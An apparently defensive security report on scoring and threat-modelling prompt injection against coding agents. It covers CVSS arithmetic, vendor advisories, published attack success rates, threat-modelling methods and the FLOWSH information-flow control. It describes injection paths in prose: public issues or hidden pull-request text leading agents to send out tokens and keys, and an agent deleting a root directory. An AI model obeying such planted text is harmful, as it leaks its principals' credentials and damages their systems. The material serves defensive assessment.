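The attack vector metric describes how remote the attacker can be. FIRST tells analysts to score a flaw in a document reader as Local, even if the victim downloaded the document, because the flaw itself does not depend on the network. A poisoned README in a project the maintainer has already downloaded fits that rule closely. The bug report fits it less well, because nobody saved it as a file and the agent fetched it from GitHub while working. Network is the better score for the bug report, though an assessor who treats it as another malicious document could defend Local.

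Attack complexity is Low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success" and High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. The stranger can't control whether the model complies, which suggests High. But FIRST also associates High with measurable effort by the attacker, and filing the same report again takes almost no effort.

Privileges Required is the easiest metric to set. It is None here because the stranger's GitHub account gives them no rights on the maintainer's machine. It would be Low for an employee who misuses a company's shared agent through an ordinary staff account.

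User interaction is Required if anyone besides the attacker has to take part. FIRST's definition also counts a process that a user started, so the value is Required here because the maintainer asked the agent to fix the issue, even though the maintainer did nothing careless. If a pipeline starts the agent whenever somebody files an issue, the value is None.

Scope is Changed if the damage reaches something controlled by a different security authority, the mechanism that decides who may access what. In FIRST's examples, a program that escapes a virtual machine and reads the host's files changes the scope. A malicious PDF that damages other files on the same computer doesn't, if the PDF reader has no authorisation system of its own. An agent without a sandbox resembles the PDF reader. But many agents have permission rules, and if the vendor calls those rules a security boundary, assessors have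 a reason to choose Changed, which raises the score.

FIRST also tells analysts to count only the access that an attack adds, much as in Chen's hatchway test. If a malicious library can already do anything the maintainer's account can, steering the agent adds no access, so the impact and the score are both zero.

The calculation below assumes high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which has the value 0.56. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the same formula as FIRST's specification:

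- Combined impact: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915
- Impact, scope unchanged: 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873
- Impact, scope changed: 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048
- Exploitability: 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The results are calculated from unrounded values. With low attack complexity (0.77) and no privileges required (0.85), exploitability depends on the attack vector (0.85 for Network, 0.55 for Local) and user interaction (0.85 for None, 0.62 for Required). The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

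| Vector, interaction, scope | Calculation | Score | Fact that the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, None, Changed | 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.730 | 10.0 | The agent starts by itself when an issue arrives, and the attack gets out of a sandbox |
| Network, Required, Changed | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594 | 9.6 | The maintainer has to ask for the fix |
| Network, Required, Unchanged | 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708 | 8.8 | No separate authority stands between the agent and the maintainer's account |
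| Local, Required, Unchanged | 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 | 7.8 | The hostile text is in a file already on the machine |

For the maintainer's unsandboxed laptop, 8.8 is the most defensible of these scores. With high complexity it would be 7.5.

Rating the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high is also an assumption. FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact they score to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. With ordinary command injection, an attacker who can run one command can usually run any other. But a model might read a token and refuse to erase a disk, so a recording of the token theft doesn't prove that the attacker could also have destroyed the maintainer's files. If the evidence supports only a loss of confidentiality, the score falls from 8.8 to 6.5.

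### What the 8.7 scores for Claude Code contain

Version 4.0 of CVSS removes some of this ambiguity. Rapid7 (2023) explains that the new version replaces Scope, which people had often criticised and misused, with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also divides user interaction into Active and Passive. Finite State, a product-security company, gives enabling macros in a document as an example of Active interaction, because the user deliberately engages with the attacker's material. Interaction is Passive if the attack depends on something the user does but could not have recognised as dangerous, as is clearly the case when a user asks an agent to fix a bug.

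Three Claude Code advisories from 2025 share a score of 8.7 and the same vector, the string of metric values behind the score. According to this vector, the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no special attack requirements or privileges, but does need passive interaction from the user. Its impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, and it has no impact on other systems.

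Two of the advisories, OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) and *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), concern command-parsing errors that bypassed the approval prompt. An attacker can exploit either error reliably only by getting text into the model's context, but their CVSS vector doesn't account for the chance that the model will ignore that text. Attack requirements, a metric introduced in CVSS 4.0, could have accounted for it. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that this metric can cover attacks that succeed only after several attempts.

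Anthropic's choice of None is still reasonable if the score covers only the parsing error. Once the model proposed a command that exploited the error, the parser let it through every time. How often an attacker can get the model to propose such a command is a separate matter that changes with every new model, whereas the parsing error stayed the same until Anthropic fixed it.

The third advisory covers the unclear trust warning, and Positive Technologies gives it the same vector. The user read a question and chose "Yes, proceed", which is close to enabling macros. The Passive rating is right only if the warning left the user unable to tell what would happen, which is the fault Anthropic admitted. Anthropic later took the position that a yes accepts everything in a project's configuration, which would make the same click Active. The Network rating is also doubtful, since the danger came from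 files in a folder on the user's own disk.

The rating of no damage to other systems implies that the developer's whole machine is part of the vulnerable system and that the harm ends there. This is a fair default, but it doesn't account for an attacker who steals a cloud password and uses it to damage a company's servers.

### LayerX's ten

LayerX rated its calendar attack on Claude Desktop 10 out of 10 but did not publish a vector. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, so that others can see how they arrived at the score.

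Under CVSS 3.1, an attack can score 10.0 only if it needs no user interaction and changes scope. LayerX's account of the attack begins with the user's request to Claude, so user interaction is Required and the score can't exceed 9.6, although LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" and writes that it needs no user interaction. The extensions run without a sandbox, which makes the attack more harmful but weakens the case for a changed scope, because the extension and the user's files are under the same authority. If the scope is unchanged, the score is 8.8, which is still high.

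It is less clear whether the attack should have a score at all. FIRST tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that an attack needs, and gives disabling security features as an example of an unreasonable one. Anthropic says the user had allowed the command runner to work without permission prompts. A standing permission that the product offers seems more ordinary than disabling a firewall, so the exclusion may not apply. But CVSS rates vulnerabilities that have already been identified, and none of its metrics covers whether the vendor promised to keep calendar text away from a command runner. A score of 10 therefore doesn't support LayerX's claim that Anthropic's product had a vulnerability.

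### Why one per cent can be a lot

Analysts calculate base scores more or less as if a working exploit exists. FIRST tells them to assume that the attacker has found the flaw and knows the target's usual defences. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for the state of the exploit, which multiplies the score by 0.94 if the attack works only in some situations. That lowers a score of 8.8 to 8.3, whether the injection succeeds half the time or once in a thousand attempts. In version 4.0, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a base score uses the most severe threat value unless somebody supplies another.

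If injection attempts are independent and each works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a stranger who can file 100 bug reports, each containing an injection with a 1 per cent chance of working, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If one maintainer in a hundred has an agent that always obeys a certain text, and the other agents never do, the text has a 1 per cent chance against a maintainer chosen at random, and sending it to the same person a hundred times doesn't improve that chance. If instead every agent obeys exactly one of a hundred different texts, each text still has a 1 per cent chance, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed. Real attacks fall somewhere between these cases. Attackers can learn from their failures and improve later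 attempts, but many strange bug reports may prompt the maintainer to switch the agent off.

The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. The formula would predict about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. In some cases, the attack evidently failed however often the attacker tried.

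An attacker who doesn't care which maintainer falls for the attack is in a better position. If one text has a 1 per cent chance of working against each of a thousand maintainers, it will succeed ten times on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed published figures, which come from three kinds of test. In one, Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked against several models. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and then ran it on the same 40. In the browser tests, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks developed against an earlier one, Opus 4.7.

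| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success per attempt | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, replayed attacks | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, replayed attacks | 15 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 15.76% | 35 of 40 scenarios |
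| Fable 5.1, browser use | 10 per scenario | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios |

The coding figures reflect the use of probes, software that checks what tools return before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a check on the model's actions. The replayed-attack test used neither protection. In that test, attacks succeeded against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and against most others between 24 and 53 per cent of the time.

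The success rate of coding attacks on Fable 5.1 rose from about 2 to 13 per cent, and from 9 to 57 per cent without probes, when Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic considers the coding tests deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the target's setup and risk detection when they try repeatedly. That is fair, though an attacker can learn a good deal about a public project's pipeline by studying it. The zero success rate for browser use may instead understate the risk, because nobody adapted those attacks to the defences they faced. Rehberger did adapt his attack to Claude Code's auto mode and got past it in most attempts.

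The successes were also unevenly spread across scenarios. If every attempt in the weaker coding test had been equally likely to succeed, at 2.05 per cent, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios instead of 18.

When a filter for cybersecurity topics flags a request to Fable 5.1, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without probes, all of the stronger attacker's successes were against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A maintainer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would often have had requests answered by Opus 4.8 instead.

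Results from one kind of task don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Fable 5.1 has the reverse pattern, with only two of 2,800 attempts succeeding in graphical interfaces, far fewer than in coding.

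### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has tried to account for an agent's powers in its AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *Agentic AI* in March. The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten features of the agent that could make an attack worse, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use, and turns the ratings into an "Agentic AI Risk Score". A threat multiplier and a factor for existing protections adjust the result, which is between 0 and 10, as in CVSS.

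AIVSS is useful here because CVSS has no direct way to record whether an agent waits for a person between steps or works unattended all night. Spektion's *AI Security* points out that AIVSS leaves the AI-specific part to each organisation, so two companies can give the same flaw different scores that suit their own deployments.

For agents with a shell, though, the extra calculation may change little. CVSS already rates their flaws as high impact because an attacker can run any command, and rating the range of tools partly counts the same fact again. A flaw that starts at 8.7 can gain only 1.3 points. OWASP also includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank values without measuring the distance between them. Going from 0.5 to 1 on a rating of autonomy may not mean twice the danger, so the final score is less exact than its decimal places suggest.

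AIVSS doesn't separate a capability from a defect. One of its examples under "Agentic AI Tool Misuse" is an agent with high privileges that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. OWASP calls this a vulnerability, although it says the agent uses "legitimate permissions to execute valid commands". It attributes the damage to a lack of limits and of confirmation for destructive actions. The vendor may have omitted these safeguards or the operator may have switched them off, and the score would be high in either case.

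Spektion notes that AIVSS depends on a published CVE and its CVSS 4.0 score. An injection that a vendor has declined to treat as a vulnerability has neither, so whoever scores it must supply the base score. OWASP effectively does this when it scores its ten general risk categories, which aren't flaws in any particular product. A company can use AIVSS to rank its own agents by risk, but not to show that a vendor owes it a patch.

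### A high risk with nothing to patch

FIRST (2023) says in its guide to CVSS version 4.0 that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Severity is what a flaw allows an attacker to do, while risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to exploit it and what the owner stands to lose.

CVSS can account for part of this through environmental metrics, which adjust a score to one organisation's setup. If the maintainer ran the agent in a container with little worth stealing, an assessor could lower all three impacts from High to Low, which would reduce the score from 8.8 to 6.3 even though the flaw in the product was the same.

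A deployment can also be dangerous when no product in it is defective. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates failed software builds, using one tool to read build logs and another to post comments on a public issue page. An attacker's proposed change contains a hidden instruction to include certain settings from the logs in the comment. The agent publishes cloud keys, a payment key and a GitHub token. Both tools work correctly with valid permissions, so a scanner looking for faulty code finds nothing.

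The company that built this agent made a serious design mistake by connecting secret logs to a public page. But the makers of the model, the agent framework and the issue tracker have no broken control to fix, so none of them would have grounds to publish a CVE.

Snyk treats risk as impact multiplied by likelihood. Suppose leaked keys would cost the company $500,000, ten attackers try each year, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of a leak within a year is about 9.6 per cent, and the expected loss is roughly $48,000. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8 in an agent that runs in an empty, disconnected sandbox could have an expected loss close to zero. If the company fixed only findings with high CVSS scores, it would patch the sandboxed agent and leave the keys in its build logs.

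## How should an assessment record an agent built to run commands?

The company whose agent published keys from its build logs needs an assessment that records, besides CVE numbers, how an outsider's text can lead to harm and who can prevent it.

### The procedure

The assessor needs access to the installed agent and its actual settings. Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only if it describes the system as it really operates, and design documents tend to simplify this.

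1. **List the principals and credentials.** Record everyone who can command the agent and every credential its commands can reach, which is often more than the agent's settings suggest.
2. **List every source of text and who can write to it.** Besides issues, emails and web pages, include the descriptions that tools supply to the model and anything the agent saved to memory in earlier sessions.
3. **List the tools and their effects.** Record what each tool can change or send, and whether the agent's job requires it. Goel ran a small agent, built on the older GPT-5.1 model, ten times on work that needed only its file tools. It used the shell in four of the runs.
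4. **Write down the boundaries.** Copy what the vendor promises for the installed version, then add the deployer's own policy, which may be stricter. Microsoft recommends deciding early what the system must never do. For a coding agent, one such rule might be that it never sends a credential to an outside server.
5. **Trace each path from an outsider's text to a consequential action.** Follow the text through the model to every tool that could do harm.
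6. **Test whether a control stops the attack.** Use a fake credential and a server that the assessor owns.
7. **Classify the result.** Choose a verdict that identifies who must act.

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) recommends tracing the paths by writing each attack as an "evil user story" with an attacker, a goal and the resulting harm. For the maintainer's agent, the story might be: "As the author of a bug report, I want the agent to send me the maintainer's token, so that I can publish code under the maintainer's name." The assessor then lists the conditions the goal depends on. For this theft, the bug report must reach the prompt, the model must comply, the agent's commands must be able to read the token, and the machine must be able to connect to the attacker's server. Removing any of these conditions prevents the theft, and only the model's compliance is a matter of chance.

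The test should therefore separate the model from the other controls. Kim and colleagues did this in their experiments by assuming that an attacker who gets hostile text into the model's input controls its output. An assessor can do the same with a script that makes the harmful tool calls in place of the model. If the sandbox blocks those calls, it should still block them after the owner changes the model. If only the model's refusal stops the attack, the assessor should record the model, the date, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, because a new model or a more persistent attacker could change the result.

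### Methods for finding the paths

Several published methods help with the lists and the tracing. STRIDE, which began at Microsoft, is the most widely used. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat-modelling methods, describes STRIDE as covering six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst usually draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and checks each element, or each interaction between elements, against the six.

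Schneider argues that checking one component at a time misses attacks made up of legitimate actions, and uses EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the example. A reviewer might find that the mailbox requires authentication, the software filters retrieved documents, only authorised people can reach the model, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component would pass, but an outsider could still extract the company's files by sending an email.

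There is some evidence for this criticism. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, which the other two found in all four processes studied. None of the three identified excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power than its task needs. That gap can't be specific to STRIDE, because one of the other methods starts from known attacks and the other builds graphs of them. The study covered only one system, which had no shell, and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which OWASP category, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

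The maintainer's case is a fairer test of STRIDE. A review of each component would probably flag the readable token and the open network connection, but as two routine problems with no obvious link. Checking each interaction along the path works better. When the issue enters the prompt, a stranger's words can pass for the maintainer's, which is spoofing. When the tool call leaves the model, the stranger gains the use of the maintainer's account, which is elevation of privilege. The criticism is right about reviews that check only the components, but STRIDE's categories work well enough when applied to a path. Schneider accepts this and proposes adding path-tracing to the older methods.

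Even an assessment with a long catalogue of threats needs to trace attack paths. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, then had to work out how one threat could make the next possible. In one of the resulting attacks, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant writes in its terms that such a purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its quotation tool returns a matching price range. An earlier update loosened the instructions of the agent that checks for such changes, so that agent raises no warning. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

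*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and finds that sorting threats along a single dimension, such as the type of attack, can hide the path of compromise. It records the part of the system affected, the boundary involved, the security property violated and the kind of agent tested. This scheme still leaves out the order of events, so an assessor would have to record the path separately.

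MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents and tools. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies it to OpenClaw and identifies dangerous features as well as missing safeguards, including the lack of any system to detect unusual behaviour while the agent runs. Checking each layer helps reveal missing safeguards, but it is less helpful for determining who is responsible for a problem. Huang gives the same critical rating to an owner's decision to let anyone message the agent, which the owner would have to correct, and to the failure to require signatures on plugins, which OpenClaw would have to correct.

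MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a project to expand ATLAS had helped add or update its material on agents, including more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity, a security company that contributed to ATLAS, describes one technique in which attackers hide stolen data in the inputs of an ordinary tool call, such as one that sends an email or edits a document. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE maps incidents to ATLAS techniques to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers depend on, because blocking one could interrupt several attacks.

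OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications gives assessors common names for their findings, such as "agent goal hijack" for EchoLeak (OWASP, 2025). But one name can cover several causes. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, "tool misuse" can result from an ambiguous request, excessive privileges or poisoned input. The operator would have caused the first, the deployer the second and an attacker the third, so assessors cannot reach a verdict from the label alone.

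| Method | Organised by | Most useful for finding | What the assessor must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat | Where an outsider's text gains someone else's authority | The path between components |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of the system | Parts of the system that nobody checked | Who is responsible |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Likely next steps and chokepoints | Attacks that nobody has catalogued |
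| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | Ten risks | Common risks, under names other people recognise | The cause and the evidence |
| Microsoft's guidance | Assets and unacceptable outcomes | What the deployer must protect, and gaps between components | Specific techniques to test |

Microsoft's guidance is the best starting point for an agent with a shell because it begins with what the deployer could lose. STRIDE is then useful for examining each path, and the other methods can help the assessor find what they overlooked.

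### Five verdicts

Each path that the assessor tests gets a verdict, based on who caused the action, what that party gained and which boundary it crossed.

| Verdict | When it applies | Who must act | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended capability, no finding | A trusted operator caused the action, or the attacker gained nothing new | Nobody | The operator's request, or proof that the attacker already had the same access |
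| Product vulnerability | An outsider gained something by crossing a boundary that the product stated or implied | The vendor | The version, the settings, the promise, and a test in which the control was on and failed |
| Unsafe default or design weakness | An outsider gained something because of the way the vendor built or configured the product, though no promised control failed | The vendor, while the deployer protects itself | The same result on a new installation, and what the vendor tells users about it |
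| Deployment fault | The deployer opened the path, against clear documentation or its own policy | The deployer | The setting or permission, and the warning or policy it contradicts |
| Accepted residual risk | The path remains after sensible precautions, and someone entitled to accept the possible loss has done so | The person who accepted it | A dated decision that describes the remaining harm and when to review it |

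An unsafe default may still receive a CVE number, but it has its own verdict here because the fix is different. The vendor has to change the default setting it ships, whereas a failed control needs a patch.

Residual risk is the easiest verdict to abuse. Microsoft says that "low likelihood" is no reason to stop work on a threat, because a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a widely used product. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. If a feature can't be defended without unacceptable harm, its makers should rethink it. Whoever accepts the risk must also have the right to do so. For example, a hosted service can't accept the loss of its customers' credentials on their behalf if it hasn't warned them of the danger.

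Sometimes one attack path needs two findings. If a vendor's list of allowed commands fails in a pipeline that also holds a token with more permissions than it needs, the vendor has to repair the list and the maintainers have to replace the token. If both problems are recorded as a single finding, the vendor's patch might appear to resolve both.

### "It can run commands" and "It's by design"

Automated tools often report the shell itself as a problem. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a scanner that produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. After scanning dozens of projects, they concluded that "every agent with tool access has critical findings". They mean the architecture always contains dangerous paths. That is a useful warning, but a finding that applies to every agent can't help a company decide which agent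 to fix.

An assessment should record who could choose the commands an agent runs and what that person would gain. "The tool can run shell commands" is not a finding because it leaves out both. Leath and Huang give a better finding in their example, where a user's message reached the model and the model's output reached the shell without a permission check or a sandbox in between. Once the assessor adds who can send those messages and what those people could already do, someone can decide whether the agent needs to change.

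A vendor's reply that a behaviour is "by design" doesn't close a finding, because it establishes only that the vendor does not intend to change the product. A vendor can intend a behaviour and also know that it is dangerous. Under OpenClaw's trust model, running commands on the host without approval is intentional. But in a draft threat model of February 2026, OpenClaw (2026) rated the remaining risk of unauthorised commands as critical, gave "Host execution without sandbox" as the reason, and recommended making the sandbox the default. An assessor who receives this reply should reconsider whether the vendor promised a boundary. If it didn't, the path is still an unsafe default, a deployment fault or a residual risk that somebody has to deal with.

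The OpenClaw draft also shows why a rating needs a written reason. It assigns the same likelihood and impact to unauthorised commands and credential theft by a malicious add-on, but its summary rates the commands high and the theft critical. A reader can't tell whether the difference is deliberate or a mistake.

### The public issue in four deployments

In each of these cases, a stranger's public issue causes an agent to read a credential and send it to the stranger's server.

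On the laptop, the maintainer has just installed the agent and hasn't changed any settings. The agent runs commands without asking and outside a sandbox, which the vendor mentions only deep in the manual. The assessment should record an unsafe default, because the stranger gained access through a setting that the vendor chose and few users would know about.

> On a new installation, text in a public issue can cause the agent to send the user's GitHub token to an outside server without asking the user. The vendor should sandbox commands by default, and until it does, the maintainer should keep the token where the agent can't access it.

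If the maintainer had switched off approval prompts despite a clear warning, this would be a deployment fault instead.

**Shared team agent.** A company's engineers share an agent whose account can publish software releases. The vendor's documentation clearly states that everyone who can message the agent shares its authority, and it recommends separate agents for people with different permissions. An engineer who isn't allowed to publish releases asks the agent to fix the issue, and the stranger gets the release token. This is a deployment fault, because the company gave an agent that reads public text a credential it didn't need for fixing bugs.

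> The team's shared agent reads public issues while holding a token that can publish releases, so a stranger can steal that token through an issue. The platform team should give the agent a token that can only propose changes to one project, and publish releases from a separate account.

In the hosted service case, the provider promises to keep its customers' data apart. One customer's agent reads the issue and sends out another customer's credential. This is a product vulnerability, and the assessor can demonstrate it safely with two test accounts. If the agent had sent out its own customer's credential, the verdict would depend on what the provider had promised about stored credentials and outgoing connections.

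> An issue read by one customer's agent can make the agent send out another customer's token, although the service promises to keep customers' data separate. The provider should fix the separation and tell affected customers to replace their tokens.

**Public build pipeline.** The maintainers use an agent to sort bug reports. Its token can only change labels on issues and expires when the job ends, and the machine holds no other credentials. The attack still works, but the stranger can only mislabel issues for a few minutes. The lead maintainer considers this tolerable, so it is an accepted residual risk.

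> A stranger can file an issue that makes the sorting agent leak its token, which can only change issue labels and expires within ten minutes. The lead maintainer accepted this risk on 1 December 2026 and will review it before the agent gains another tool or permission.

If the same pipeline had contained a release token, the assessment would record a deployment fault. If the maintainers had restricted the agent to a few commands and the software had failed to enforce the restriction, as happened with Gemini CLI, the assessment would record a vulnerability for the vendor to fix.

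### Controls that stop the attack or limit the harm

Isolation can remove the finding, because a container with no credentials gives the stranger nothing to steal. A manipulated agent could still damage the project's files in the container, so the assessor should check that path separately. Isolation also protects against a tool whose maker changes what it does after the user has approved it. Schneider recommends checking that a tool's description hasn't changed, but points out that the tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. The check then misses the change, and the sandbox has to contain the tool.

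Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the harm without stopping the attack, as in the pipeline. Restricting outgoing connections can prevent the theft but not the deletion of files.

Another approach is to separate reading from acting. One model, with no tools, reads the strangers' text and returns a limited answer, such as a label from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks the answer before the agent acts on it. Aviv and colleagues propose a similar rule for payments, under which a merchant's text may report a price but can never justify raising the user's spending limit. Separating reading from acting suits an agent that sorts bug reports. It is harder to do for an agent that fixes bugs, because a label can't describe a bug in enough detail to be useful, and free text can carry the stranger's instructions to the model that acts.

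### Information-flow control and FLOWSH

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them as programs use the data. Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH at Microsoft to do this for an agent's shell, and described it in November 2026. A label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When a command combines data from several sources, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

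FLOWSH gives each command a label that combines (⊔) the labels of everything that may have influenced it:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox, records the files it opens and routes its network traffic through a proxy, so nobody has to predict from the command's text what it will do. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command finishes, and FLOWSH then applies them if the rules allow it or a person approves. Network requests can't be undone, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. In the researchers' tests, the proxy could send a request only if everything that influenced it was trusted or if the destination was allowed to read the data.

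On the maintainer's laptop, the stranger's issue would make the conversation untrusted. After the agent read the token, only the maintainer would be allowed to receive the command's data. A request to the stranger's server would therefore fail both conditions, regardless of the issue's wording or the agent's model.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, running each three times, and built 19 attacks from the tasks that involved untrusted data. They compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes and with a simpler form of information-flow control that asked about every shell command. In the first of two settings, each defence asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, and the approver always answered correctly. In the second, nobody was available to give approval.

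| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which permits everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Simpler information-flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
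| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, approvals fell from 9.7 per completed task with the lax sandbox to 0.4 with FLOWSH, while the share of tasks completed fell from 77.5 to 67.8 per cent. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model when an approver was available, the first request for approval concerned the attack. But real people are not ideal approvers, and Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with the information that FLOWSH can show them.

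Without an approver, FLOWSH reduced usefulness mainly in the work where protection matters most. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of 27 that combined untrusted and private data. An unattended agent that uses public bug reports to fix a company's private code would need both kinds of data. FLOWSH also made tasks take 17 to 34 per cent longer and use 17 to 55 per cent more tokens. It stops every process when a command ends, so it can't support tasks that need a server to keep running in the background.

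The protection depends on correct labels, and the prototype assigns them to whole websites. Suppose the company lists GitHub as a permitted reader of its private code so that the agent can upload changes. The shell's check would then also allow a request to post the code in a public GitHub comment. An assessor could fairly call this a design weakness, because the company cannot permit one part of the site and forbid another.
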